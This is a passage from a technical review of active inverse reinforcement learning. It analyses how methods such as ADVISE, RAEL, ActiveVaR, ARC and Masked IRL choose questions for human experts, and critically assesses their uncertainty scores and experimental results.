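$F$ measures uncertainty in the demonstrations, $G$ measures uncertainty in the learned policy, and the weight $w_p$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. Odom and Natarajan do not report the value of $w_p$ they used.

Both $F$ and $G$ are entropies. If the actions in a state have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, their entropy is

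$$H = -\sum_{a=1}^{m} p_a \ln p_a .$$

It is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln m$, when all actions are equally likely. With four actions the maximum is about 1.386 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. For $F$, the probabilities are the demonstrator's smoothed action frequencies. For $G$, they come from a Boltzmann policy, which takes better actions more often:

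$$p(s, a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}} .$$

Odom and Natarajan include the policy because many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the reward can be very uncertain even when the best action is clear.

The paper defines a group's score as the average of its states' uncertainties, but its pseudocode uses their sum. This can change which group the learner asks about first. Suppose one group has 20 states with an uncertainty of 0.3 each, and another has three states with an uncertainty of 1.2 each. Averaging selects the smaller group (1.2 against 0.3), while summing selects the larger one (6.0 against 3.6), even though the learner is already fairly sure about its states. A sum makes sense if the aim is to correct as many states as possible with each answer, but it can delay questions about a small group in which every action is wrong. The paper does not make clear which version produced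 the results.

The pseudocode also never removes a group after the expert has answered. Her advice can lower $G$, but $F$ depends only on the demonstrations, so it stays the same. If $F$ has enough weight, a literal implementation could ask the expert the same question repeatedly. The text describes going through the groups in order, which suggests that Odom and Natarajan intended to ask about each group only once.

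### Why a consistent mistake can look certain

The following values of $F$, calculated for a state with four actions and add-one smoothing, show what it measures.

| The demonstrator's record in the state | $F$ in nats |
|---|---|
| No visits | 1.386 |
| One visit | 1.332 |
| Ten visits, with action counts 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.334 |
| Ten visits, with action counts 5, 5, 0 and 0 | 1.103 |
| Ten visits, always the same action | 0.755 |
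| One hundred visits, always the same action | 0.162 |

Ten identical mistakes give 0.755, just as ten identical correct actions do, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the actions are right. The variation in the fourth row, however, may be harmless. In an open part of a grid, going right and going down can both lie on a shortest route, and a good demonstrator may do each half the time. If ADVISE used only $F$, it would ask about that square before the consistent mistake. More recordings make this problem worse, since after one hundred repetitions the mistaken action looks almost certain.

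$F$ also does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. One visit and ten very mixed visits get nearly the same score, although the first case would probably benefit from more demonstrations and the second from the expert's judgement.

ADVISE is meant to correct systematic mistakes, but if the demonstrator always makes the same mistake, $F$ steers the learner away from asking about it. $F$ helps find the difficult states when the demonstrator chooses actions at random in them, as in the 2015 experiment.

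### How far the learned policy can compensate

With $w_p = 0.5$, the state with the consistent mistake outranks the one with counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1 only if its $G$ is at least 0.58 higher. Whether this happens depends on what the learner has learned from the demonstrations in other states.

In the two-exit example from the section on disagreement, $G$ doesn't help detect the demonstrator's mistake. The demonstrator always takes the exit to the pit, so the program gives the pit a reward of 1 and the goal a reward of −1. The Boltzmann policy then takes the pit exit 88 per cent of the time, and $G$ is 0.37 nats out of a possible 0.69. $G$ would be the same if the demonstrator always took the goal exit, because the learner fits its reward to whichever exit the demonstrator takes.

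$G$ does help when demonstrations in other states contradict the mistake. Suppose there are four start states, each with two exits that lead to a goal, a pit or a dead end. The discount factor is again 0.5 and $r_{\max}$ is 1. With Odom and Natarajan's weights of 1,000 on demonstrations and 500 on advice, the program first returns a reward of 1 for the goal, −1 for the dead end and 0 for the pit. The learned policy is shown below.

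| Exits at the start | Demonstrator takes | Learned policy favours | $G$ in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and dead end (two starts) | Goal | Goal, 88% | 0.37 |
| Dead end and pit (one start) | Dead end | Pit, 73% | 0.58 |
| Goal and pit (one start) | Pit, by mistake | Goal, 73% | 0.58 |

The choices rank the goal above the dead end, the dead end above the pit and the pit above the goal, which is impossible. $G$ is highest at the two starts where the learned policy departs from the demonstrator. Correct advice about either one leads the program to give the goal a reward of 1 and both the pit and the dead end a reward of −1, so the agent takes the goal exit wherever there is one. The adviser knows which of the two choices was the mistake, which can't be determined from $G$.

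$G$ also rises when the choice between actions doesn't matter. If two routes are equally good under the learned reward, the Boltzmann policy takes both equally often, and an expert's advice about them adds nothing useful. If the agent's actions no longer have any effect once it reaches a goal or falls into a pit, all actions tie there and $G$ is at its maximum, unless the programmer excludes these states.

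The size of $G$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because the Boltzmann formula has no temperature, which usually controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. In the commute, the Q-values of the two roads are 8.82 and 8.1, which gives $G = 0.63$. Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change which road is better, but it lowers $G$ to 0.006. With $\delta = 0$, the rewards from the linear program grow in proportion to $r_{\max}$, so the choice of this bound in effect sets the temperature. If $r_{\max}$ is very large, $G$ is close to zero except where actions tie or nearly tie, and if it is very small, $G$ is close to its maximum everywhere. In both cases, the ranking of most states depends on $F$. Dividing the Q-values by their typical spread before computing $G$ would remove this dependence on reward scale.

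### Results with one state per question

These are the percentages of games that the learned policies won in the 2015 Wumpus World experiment.

| How the learner chose the states | 1 piece of advice | 3 pieces | 5 pieces | 10 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty | 0 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
| At random | 3.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 |

With ten pieces of advice, choosing by uncertainty won more than three times as many games as choosing at random. With one, three or five pieces, it won fewer games than choosing at random, and with one or three it fell below the 0.8 per cent that the learner achieved from demonstrations alone. Odom and Natarajan say that their method wins when it can ask for enough advice, but they do not explain why it does worse with less. It may be because states the demonstrator never visited have the highest $F$, so the first questions may have concerned squares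 that hardly matter. The differences with few pieces of advice may also be chance, since random advice did worse with three pieces than with one, and the paper does not report the number of trials.

### Results with groups

In 2016, Odom and Natarajan ran 100 trials each in Wumpus World, Sailing and Traffic Signals. The demonstrator made systematic mistakes and also acted at random about 10 per cent of the time, which ensured that the recordings covered the state space. Odom and Natarajan compared ADVISE with three baselines: demonstrations alone, advice about the most uncertain single states, and advice about randomly chosen states.

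ADVISE did best in all three tasks, especially Sailing and Traffic Signals, where it was well ahead after only a few questions. Asking about single uncertain states also improved the policy as the number of questions grew, but more slowly, while random questions brought no steady improvement. The results are in graphs, without a table of values.

With the same number of questions, ADVISE gets more information than the baselines, because one answer about a group of 20 traffic states covers as many states as 20 answers about single states. But each group question is more work for the expert, who must look through the group and find advice that suits most of it. Counting questions therefore overstates the time that grouping saves her. Odom and Natarajan also did not test randomly chosen groups, so the experiment can't show how much the uncertainty score contributes once the states are grouped.

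They also measured how well k-means had grouped the states. In each group, they counted the states that shared the most common optimal action.

| Task | States in a group that suits them | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Wumpus World | 94.2% | 25% |
| Sailing | 91.3% | 33.3% |
| Traffic Signals | 69.58% | 6.3% |

In Traffic Signals, about 78 of the 256 states were in a group where most other states needed a different action. These percentages are hard to judge without the number of groups, which the paper does not give. If each group held only one state, the percentage would be 100 in every task, but asking about groups would save no questions.

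The simulated adviser was always correct, but in these experiments "correct" could mean recommending the actions that were optimal in the largest number of states in the group, so the advice could be wrong for misplaced states. The success in Traffic Signals suggests that ADVISE can tolerate some wrong advice of this kind. It is little evidence that ADVISE can tolerate an adviser who misunderstands a question or holds a false belief, because her mistakes could affect a whole group at once.

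To test how much the grouping matters, Odom and Natarajan replaced k-means in Wumpus World and Sailing with perfect groups made by hand, then moved more and more states into the wrong groups. At 50 per cent quality, half the states were in the wrong group and received wrong advice. Performance fell in both tasks as the groups got worse, as expected, since demonstrations cannot reverse advice in their program.

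### The drone

The last test used a real quadcopter. It had to fly past three waypoints in the corners of a room, in the right order, and return to its starting point before its battery ran out. It flew at a constant height and could move in four directions. The controls were imprecise, so 40 per cent of the demonstrated actions were noisy.

The noisy demonstrations were not enough to learn a reasonable policy, and advice about groups made the drone more reliable. Odom and Natarajan call the test a proof of concept, which fits better than their conclusion that the algorithm works in large, realistic problems. They compared ADVISE only with a learner that had demonstrations and no advice, and moving in four directions at one height is a small problem by the standards of robotics. The test does show that the method can cope with imprecise demonstrations on real hardware.

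None of these experiments included an adviser who gave all her advice in advance, although the paper claims an advantage over that approach. Showing that the learner's chosen questions beat random ones doesn't establish that advantage, because a sensible adviser doesn't pick states at random.

### Asking about rules instead of lists of states

The same researchers and their colleagues later applied the idea outside IRL. Much of this work replaces lists of states with rules in first-order logic, which can refer to any object with a certain property. In an example from *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* (Odom and Natarajan, 2018), the adviser says that a car being passed on the right should move to the right lane rather than stay where it is. This rule applies to any car in that situation on any stretch of road, so nobody has to group the states first. The paper's system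 learns a policy directly, without a reward, and uses both the advice and the data in every update.

*Learning through Advice-Seeking via Transfer*, by Odom, Kumaraswamy and colleagues, helps the expert come up with such rules by translating rules from another subject into drafts she can correct. From the rule that students write papers with their advisers, the program might produce the rule that an actor works under anyone involved in the same film. This rule is too broad because it also makes actors work under each other, so the expert can add that the other person must be a director. With random errors in 20 per cent of the training data, the method did as well as or better than two methods that transfer rules without an expert. However, the translated rules may not concern the places where the learner is most uncertain.

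In *Few-Shot Induction of Generalized Logical Concepts via Human Guidance* (Das, Ramanan and colleagues, 2020), a program learns a concept from one or a few examples and asks a person for help as it learns. For instance, it has to find a definition that covers L-shapes of any size after seeing a single L-shape built of blocks. Many definitions fit one example, so the program asks the person which constraints to include.

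### A direct comparison with advice given in advance

Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, ran the comparison that was missing in 2016, though for planning rather than IRL. Their planner has no demonstrations. It breaks a large task into smaller ones, as a builder might divide a house into foundation, walls and roof, and often has several methods for doing so. For each method it simulates a few steps ahead and calculates the score

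$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{D} + A ,$$

where $L$ is the length of the simulated plan and $D$ is the number of goals still unmet. $A$ is the number of the expert's preferences that favour the method minus the number that oppose it. A Boltzmann formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the planner asks the expert if their entropy exceeds 0.5. The expert decides how general her answer is, from this one case to every task of the same type.

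Das and colleagues gave the planner 10 minutes per problem in 12 domains, including the card game Freecell and the Towers of Hanoi. The planner solved more problems and produced shorter plans on average when it asked for preferences during planning than when it received them all in advance, asked at random moments or had none. When a preference applied to a decision, it changed that decision 86.88 per cent of the time if the planner had asked for it, compared with 77.17 per cent if it was given in advance. The gap was 21 percentage points in Freecell but only 1 point in three other domains. These results support Odom and Natarajan's argument that advice experts give too early often makes no difference.

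The advantage depends on how well the expert can foresee the problems. In Freecell and the Towers of Hanoi, the expert needed only a little practice to write good preferences in advance, and even one general rule per game shortened the plans. In the Depots domain, preferences given in advance led to very long plans in two problems. The researchers played the expert themselves, so the study does not show how well an outsider would do in either role.

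The planner may also ask more often than "only when needed" suggests. With two methods, the entropy falls to 0.5 only when one has a probability of about 80 per cent, which requires a score lead of about 1.39. A simulated plan of five steps that leaves two goals unmet scores 0.7, so it cannot lead by that much without the expert's preferences. By this formula, the planner will ask about most new decisions unless the simulation comes very close to finishing the task. A single preference for one method over the other then creates a lead of about 2, which is enough to stop further questions about the same choice and usually outweighs the simulation. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their planner does not check preferences and assumes that the user is an expert.

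### A few questions in video games

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) uses RAEL, the most recent descendant of ADVISE, for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies the reward. RAEL measures only the entropy of the learned policy, the counterpart of $G$. It looks for the most uncertain state among those the agent meets in test runs, so the expert isn't asked about states the agent never reaches. The expert names the preferred actions and can add the condition that makes them right. In Seaquest, a submarine game, she might say that the agent should move up whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is on the screen.

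The expert answered at most three questions in the game Kangaroo and at most five in Seaquest. Golivand and colleagues then checked how many rules the learned policy followed from a reference list written by the language model GPT-5.

| Advice | Kangaroo with one enemy | Simplified Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| On request, actions only | 75% | 44% |
| On request, actions and conditions | 100% | 75% |

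A few answers therefore had a large effect. They were more useful because the games were simplified versions with fewer threats, and because the Kangaroo list had only four rules, so each rule was worth 25 percentage points.

In the same Kangaroo game, advice given in advance left the result at 25 per cent. The only such rule that Golivand and colleagues quote, to go up whenever the agent is on a ladder, doesn't deal with the enemy, so the content of the advice may explain part of the difference. In a version without enemies, this rule did harm. It raised the estimated value of climbing, so the agent learned to climb down the ladder in order to climb up again. On the reference list, however, the harm appeared only when the researchers combined advance advice with extra rewards, and the policy then followed two of three rules instead of all three.

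Asking at the right moment does not remove this danger. Whenever RAEL's agent takes an advised action in a state where the advice applies, the training target for that action is at least a small margin $\delta$ above the estimated values of the alternatives, even if the action turned out badly. Golivand and colleagues nevertheless call the advice a soft constraint, because the agent follows it only some of the time.

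## Other questions an expert can answer

ADVISE and RAEL both ask an expert which actions to prefer, though they choose their questions differently. Other researchers have asked experts other kinds of questions, which vary in how much they reveal about the reward and how much work they take.

| What the expert does | What the answer reveals about the reward | Main cost to the expert |
|---|---|---|
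| Names the right action in one state | No other action there has a higher Q-value | Judging a situation out of context |
| Demonstrates from a chosen starting point | The same, for every state along the way | Performing the task well |
| Marks stretches of a trajectory as good or bad | Which of the agent's actions were right | Watching the whole trajectory |
| Names subgoals | Which states a successful route passes through | Knowing how the task breaks down |
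| Picks the better of two trajectories | Which one has the higher total reward | Weighing everything that differs between them |
| Gives an instruction in words | Which features matter, and sometimes in which direction | Little, if the program can interpret the words |

Most of the methods below keep a probability for each candidate reward instead of computing a single reward with a linear program. After each answer from the expert, they raise the probability of the rewards that would explain it. The next section covers the formula for this update.

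### The right action in a chosen state

The simplest answer an expert can give is to name one action, but it is difficult to choose which state to ask about. In 2009, Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed Active Sampling, in which the learner asks about the state where it is least certain of the right action. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), Cohn, Durfee and Singh proposed asking about the state where an answer would most improve the agent's behaviour.

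For each possible question, their algorithm goes through all the answers the expert might give. It updates the probabilities of the rewards as if it had received that answer, makes a new plan, and calculates how much better the new plan is than the old one. The expected gain from asking about state $s$ is

$$\sum_a P(a \mid s)\,\big[V_a(\text{new plan}) - V_a(\text{old plan})\big],$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is the chance that the expert answers $a$, and $V_a$ is the value of a plan from the agent's current state, averaged over the rewards that remain plausible after that answer.

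The two rules can disagree. Suppose an agent must pass two junctions. At junction A, left and right are equally likely to be the better choice, and the better one is worth 1 more. At junction B, there is a 90 per cent chance that left is better by 1 and a 10 per cent chance that right is better by 8. Active Sampling selects A for the question because the agent is less certain there. But without an answer, the agent loses an average of 0.5 at A and 0.8 at B, where it goes left. The question about B is therefore worth more if the expert's answers are always correct.

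Cohn and his co-authors compared their rule with Active Sampling on a 21 × 21 grid with 2,500 candidate rewards, each placing two attractive or unpleasant regions on the grid. The agent started in a corner and could ask up to five questions. With a discount factor of 0.2, when only rewards near the start matter, their rule did better throughout, and Active Sampling did about as well as random questions. With a discount factor of 0.99, Active Sampling was ahead after four and five questions. Their rule looks only one question ahead, and the best next question isn't always the best start to a series.

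The researchers' own rule takes about 200 times as long as Active Sampling to evaluate a question. In a simulated driving task, they therefore used Active Sampling to make a shortlist of questions and their own rule to choose from it. When computing time was short, this combination did at least as well as either rule alone. The expert in these tests was a program, so the tests do not show how easily a person could judge an isolated traffic scene.

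### Choosing where a demonstration should start

Recent work asks for whole demonstrations and chooses where they should start. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each starting state by its expected information gain,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid r, s}\big[\log p(\tau \mid r, s) - \log p(\tau \mid s)\big].$$

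The learner draws a reward $r$ from its current beliefs and simulates a trajectory $\tau$ that an expert with this reward might produce from state $s$. It then scores $s$ by comparing how likely the trajectory is under $r$ with how likely it is on average over all plausible rewards. The score is high if experts with different rewards would behave differently starting from $s$, and zero if they would all behave the same way.

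Information gain avoids the weakness of entropy-based scores like the one in ADVISE, which can be high where the choice of action doesn't matter. One of the test grids has a "jail" square that the agent can never leave. With an earlier entropy-based rule, the learner asked only for demonstrations that started there and learned nothing from them. Information gain did better than this rule, random questions and two other baselines on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 random sets of rewards and on a 7 × 7 grid with 16. The experts were again simulated.

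The learner learned more from a whole trajectory than from a single action. On both grids, it learned even more from as many single actions as a trajectory contains, about nine on average, because it could choose the state for each one. The better question to ask therefore depends on whether the expert would rather demonstrate a whole trajectory or give an action for each of nine separate states.

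More information about the reward doesn't always improve behaviour. A learner that knows the back street is the better way to work doesn't need to know exactly how unpleasant the traffic jam is. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask for the demonstration that should reveal most about the learner's mistakes. For every state and alternative action, they classify the loss from the learner's current choice as zero, less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, or more. If the learner loses less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step, its total discounted loss is below $\epsilon$, since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

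They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below $\epsilon$ with a chosen probability, and describe it as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators. The bound applies if the expert's mistakes are random, become rarer the worse they are, and occur at a rate the learner knows. It doesn't cover a driver who takes the main road because they wrongly believe it is quicker, since that mistake isn't random.

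### Marking good and bad stretches

An expert who can't perform a task may still recognise when someone else does it badly. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) uses this ability in an algorithm called ARC. The agent shows the expert a trajectory, and the expert marks where it changes from good to bad or back. ARC treats every action in a good stretch as optimal and every action in a bad stretch as a mistake.

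A "good" label has the same meaning as a demonstrated action and would fit into the 2013 linear program in the same way. A "bad" label means that at least one alternative is better, but does not identify which. This condition cannot be written as a set of linear inequalities that must all hold, which is one reason to use probabilities instead. If $p$ is the probability that the expert would choose an action under some reward, ARC uses $p$ as the probability of a "good" label and $1-p$ as the probability of a "bad" one. This is inaccurate when two actions tie for best, because each then has a $p$ of at most 0.5, although an expert who knows that both are right would always label them good.

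To choose a trajectory, ARC draws several plausible rewards and simulates an agent that acts optimally under each. It then estimates how much the expert's labels on each trajectory would change the probabilities it assigns to possible rewards, giving later steps less weight, and shows her the trajectory with the largest expected change.

Cui and Niekum compared ARC with Active Sampling in 100 random 8 × 8 grids with 48 features. In each round, a simulated expert marked points in one trajectory of up to eight steps for ARC, or gave the right action in eight states for Active Sampling. Active Sampling learned more per round, though ARC slowly caught up. But the expert had to mark only about two points in each trajectory, so ARC learned faster when the researchers counted each mark or demonstrated action as one unit of effort.

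A rough calculation explains both results. Suppose one of four actions is right and the learner has no idea which. Naming the right action gives the learner 2 bits of information, while calling one of the four good or bad gives it 0.81 bits on average. Eight named actions therefore provide up to 16 bits, or 2 per unit of effort. Eight labels provide at most 6.5 bits, but if the expert can supply them by marking only two points, that is up to 3.2 bits per unit.

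A count of the expert's marks doesn't include the time she spends watching the trajectory and deciding where it went wrong. Cui and Niekum planned a user study to see how well people can do this, but their tests used an optimal policy in place of a human expert.

### Asking where a mistake would cost most

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by how badly the agent might perform. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, takes the policy that is best under the most probable reward and draws many other plausible rewards. For each state, it calculates how much the agent would lose under each of these rewards by following its policy from there. It then takes the 95th percentile of these losses, known in finance as the value at risk. The expert either names the right action in the state where this value is highest or critiques a trajectory that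 starts there.

At the two junctions above, the 95th percentile of the loss is 1 at A and 8 at B, so ActiveVaR selects B for the next question. Suppose the chance that right is better at B falls to 4 per cent, but the loss from going left rises to 20. The average loss at B is still 0.8, but the 95th percentile is zero because the chance of a loss is below 5 per cent. ActiveVaR then selects A, even though the possible loss at B is much larger. A higher percentile would reflect that loss, but estimating one reliably takes more samples.

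Bajgar and his co-authors also point out that the state with the highest loss isn't always the best one to ask about, because the loss from a state includes later mistakes. Suppose the same plausible rewards imply a mistake worth 0.1 at one junction and a mistake worth 1 at the next, with a discount factor of 0.95. The loss from the first junction is $0.1 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.05$, so ActiveVaR queries the expert about the right action there, even though the more serious mistake comes one step later. Critiques largely avoid this problem because the trajectory includes both junctions.

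In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the agent's loss faster than Active Sampling and random questions when the expert answered by naming actions. On another grid, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. When the expert answered with critiques, ActiveVaR learned less per question than ARC but chose each question in 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for ARC. Brown and his co-authors describe this as a speedup of three orders of magnitude, but the ratio of their figures is about 86,000. These times probably exclude sampling plausible rewards, which ActiveVaR also has to do.

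ActiveVaR can also stop asking questions once the 95th percentile is below a chosen limit in every state, such as 5 per cent of the best possible return. This stopping rule is only as reliable as the learner's beliefs. If the expert consistently gives the same wrong answer, the learner becomes more confident in a wrong reward and may stop asking too early.

### Naming the states that every route must pass

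In the method Pan and colleagues used in 2018, the expert gives one or two full demonstrations and names subgoals before the agent asks anything. Subgoals are states that practically every successful route passes through, such as the exit from a room. The agent then tries to reach them one after another. If it needs more than the minimum number of steps plus an allowance of between 5 and 20, the expert demonstrates that part of the route and the agent learns again. This query rule is simple, but someone has to know the minimum number of steps.

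The experiments used grids of 12 × 12, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 squares and a parking task with about 5,000 states. The baselines were ordinary IRL, a version in which the expert repeated the whole task whenever the agent failed, and a version with random subgoals. In the parking task, the agent came close to optimal performance with fewer demonstrated steps than any baseline needed. Random subgoals worked on the smallest grid but not on the 16 × 16 grid, so the choice of subgoals matters. People chose the method's subgoals, but a route-finding program produced the demonstrations, so the reduction is in recorded steps rather than human time.

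A subgoal is weaker evidence about the reward than Pan and his co-author suggest. They argue that states appearing in more demonstrations usually have higher rewards, but everyone who leaves a room uses the door, even if standing in the doorway has no value. If the learner gives the doorway a high reward, the agent may prefer to stay there. It is safer to use subgoals as their query rule does, to divide the task and decide which part needs another demonstration.

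### Asking about what the demonstrator overlooked

Unlike these studies, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measured how hard people find the questions. It also addresses a common reason for poor demonstrations, which is that people can attend to only a few things at once. For example, someone guiding a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person.

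Their robot describes each trajectory by features, such as the cup's distance from the laptop and how upright it is. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot has to learn the weights. It first estimates them from the demonstrations, and then sorts the features into three groups:

- Well-taught features, which the demonstrator handled consistently.
- Underspecified features, which matter for the task but got too little attention in the demonstrations. The robot finds them with a test from the team's earlier work, based on the variance in the data.
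- Irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table. To find these, the researchers ask a language model ten times whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary for the task, and follow the majority.

The robot then changes its beliefs about the weights before it asks its first question. It summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a normal distribution, with a mean for each weight and a precision, which is high when the robot is confident. It then adjusts this distribution differently for each group, and Merker and her co-authors call the result the informed prior.

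| Features | Mean of the weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so the robot has no opinion |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Share of "irrelevant" votes times the median precision of the well-taught features |

For example, if nine of the ten replies call the apple irrelevant and the median precision is 20, the apple's weight gets a precision of 18. That is a standard deviation of about 0.24 around zero, so strong evidence could still move the weight away from zero. The 2013 program uses a single weight, $\lambda_t$, for everything in the demonstrations, whereas Merker and her co-authors in effect give the demonstrations full weight on some features and none on others.

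Next, the robot shows the person two trajectories and asks which she prefers. It picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. Because the robot is now uncertain mainly about the underspecified features, the two trajectories usually differ in those features without a special rule requiring it.

The robot can also tell the expert which feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to a person, and ask her to focus on it. It then treats her answer as a judgement about that feature alone. Suppose one trajectory stays further from the person but tilts the cup. She may normally reject it because of the tilt, and the robot would have to work out why. If she is asked to focus on distance, she chooses it, and the robot learns that more distance is better, but not how much tilt an extra ten centimetres would justify.

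#### Results in simulation

The researchers simulated two kitchen and table scenes, each with four relevant features and four distracting objects. The simulated demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations and ignored one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 combinations of scene and ignored features. The main baseline used the same kind of question and information-gain rule but kept the original beliefs from the demonstrations. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest.

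Averaged over all combinations, the informed prior beat this baseline by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in the scene with a stove, when the demonstrator had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. This is the best of many comparisons, each based on five runs, so the averages are a better guide to what a user can expect.

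Other baselines help explain the gain. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the main baseline but worse than the full method, so discarding careless demonstrations also helped. Another baseline, which kept the original beliefs but chose questions about the underspecified features, also learned more slowly than the informed prior. This suggests that asking about the right feature is not enough if the robot starts with a wrong belief about it.

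The robot discarded good information and started with a worse reward when it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as underspecified. When the person was told what to look at and only one feature was underspecified, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the weight on that feature kept growing at the expense of the others. Merker and her co-authors suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but leave this to later work. They simulated only demonstrators who ignored a feature, so the results do not cover someone who consistently gets it wrong.

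#### The user study

In the study, twelve people each tried all four combinations of original or informed prior, with or without instructions on what to look at. They answered 10 questions per condition in each of two tasks. The informed prior and the instructions each led to a better reward (p < 0.001 for both). They helped about equally on their own, and the improvement was largest when they were combined.

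The instructions also made the questions easier to answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their workload at an average of 24.7 with neither aid, 25.1 with the informed prior alone, 17.6 with instructions alone and 17.2 with both. But they did not clearly prefer the conditions with instructions when they ranked all four. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features.

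The study made the robot's task easier in several ways. A program produced the careless demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct division of features and told participants what it should aim for, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. The results therefore show that people can apply given preferences more effectively with this help, but not that the robot can discover participants' own preferences after they have taught it badly.

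Merker and her co-authors also compared these participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected the robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was much lower for answering questions (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.205).

### From a sentence to a constraint

People usually give advice in sentences, which can't affect a reward until someone connects the words to states, features or actions. In Odom and Natarajan's example, the advice is to come to a complete stop at all stop signs. "At all stop signs" describes a set of states, so the state must include the distance to the next sign and whether that sign applies to the car. "A complete stop" refers to speed, so the state must also include speed.

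Position and speed are still not enough, because a car that crosses the line at walking pace may be rolling through, or it may have stopped and just set off again. The reward in a Markov decision process depends only on the present state, so someone has to add to the state a record of whether the car has already stopped at this sign.

The advice can then take several forms. As an action preference, it ranks braking above the other actions in every state where the car is close to a sign, still moving and yet to stop. In the 2013 program, this requires a separate entry for each such state. As a state preference, it ranks standing at the line above being past it without having stopped. A third option is to define a feature that equals 1 when the car crosses a line without stopping. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and $w$ is the weight of this one, the whole sentence becomes a single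 inequality:

$$w \le -\delta .$$

This covers every stop sign, including those on roads nobody has demonstrated. But it only penalizes rolling through. If each second of delay lowers the reward by 1 and a full stop takes three seconds, then, ignoring discounting, the agent will stop only if $w$ is below −3, and the sentence doesn't contain this number. The action preference is stricter because it requires braking to be at least as good as the alternatives even with the delay included.

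### Language models as interpreters

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses language models to make some of these connections automatically. A robot learns to hand over a coffee mug from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state is 19 numbers that give the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, a table, a laptop and a person. When there are few demonstrations, the learned reward may depend on the person's position even though the demonstrator was only avoiding the laptop.

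The researchers give the instruction and a description of the state to the language model GPT-4o, which marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For the laptop instruction, only the positions of the hand and the laptop should get a 1. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises the reward function if its output changes when it should not:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{19} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big| .$$

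Here $m_j$ is the mark for number $j$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to number $j$. The training loss is the usual IRL loss for failing to explain the demonstrations, plus this penalty multiplied by a weight. The penalty is zero for numbers with a mark of 1, so the reward can depend on them freely.

Some instructions are too vague to mark. If someone says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same start and end points and suggests what the person was avoiding. If the robot's hand kept clear of the table, the instruction becomes "Stay away from the table".

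Each simulated user wanted the robot to approach, avoid or ignore each of five things, such as the laptop or the person's face. This gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case of ignoring everything. In simulation and on a real robot arm, Masked IRL performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that learn from demonstrations and language, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

The method can fail if the language model makes a mistake. Hwang and colleagues considered setting numbers marked irrelevant to zero, but a wrong mark would then remove useful information completely. With a penalty, clear enough demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark. If an instruction is vague and the demonstration avoids several objects, GPT-5 returns every possible interpretation and the algorithm trains on all of them, including ones the person did not mean. The model could also mistake an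 accidental swerve for a deliberate one, since its task is to explain why the demonstration differs from the shortest path.

The marks show which parts of the state matter, but not whether the robot should approach the laptop or avoid it. The algorithm has to learn this from the demonstrations that accompany each instruction. If people say "Stay away from the laptop" and then carelessly move the mug towards it, the algorithm will use the correct marks to focus on the laptop, but will learn the wrong behaviour from the demonstration. Language used in this way can make up for a shortage of demonstrations, but unlike preference advice, it can't outweigh a bad one.

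## Treating demonstrations and preferences as uncertain evidence

Most of the methods in the previous section keep a probability for each candidate reward and update it after every answer. Demonstrations and preference advice can be combined in the same way. Instead of turning a remark into a constraint, the program calculates how likely the adviser would be to make it if a given reward were the true one. This number is the likelihood of the remark. Demonstrated actions have likelihoods too, and Bayes' theorem multiplies them all together:

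$$p(r \mid D, A) \;\propto\; p(r)\; p(D \mid r)\; p(A \mid r) .$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $A$ is the advice. The prior $p(r)$ is the probability of reward $r$ before any evidence, and the left side is the posterior. The formula assumes that, given the reward, the adviser's errors are independent of the demonstrator's.

### Three mornings and one remark

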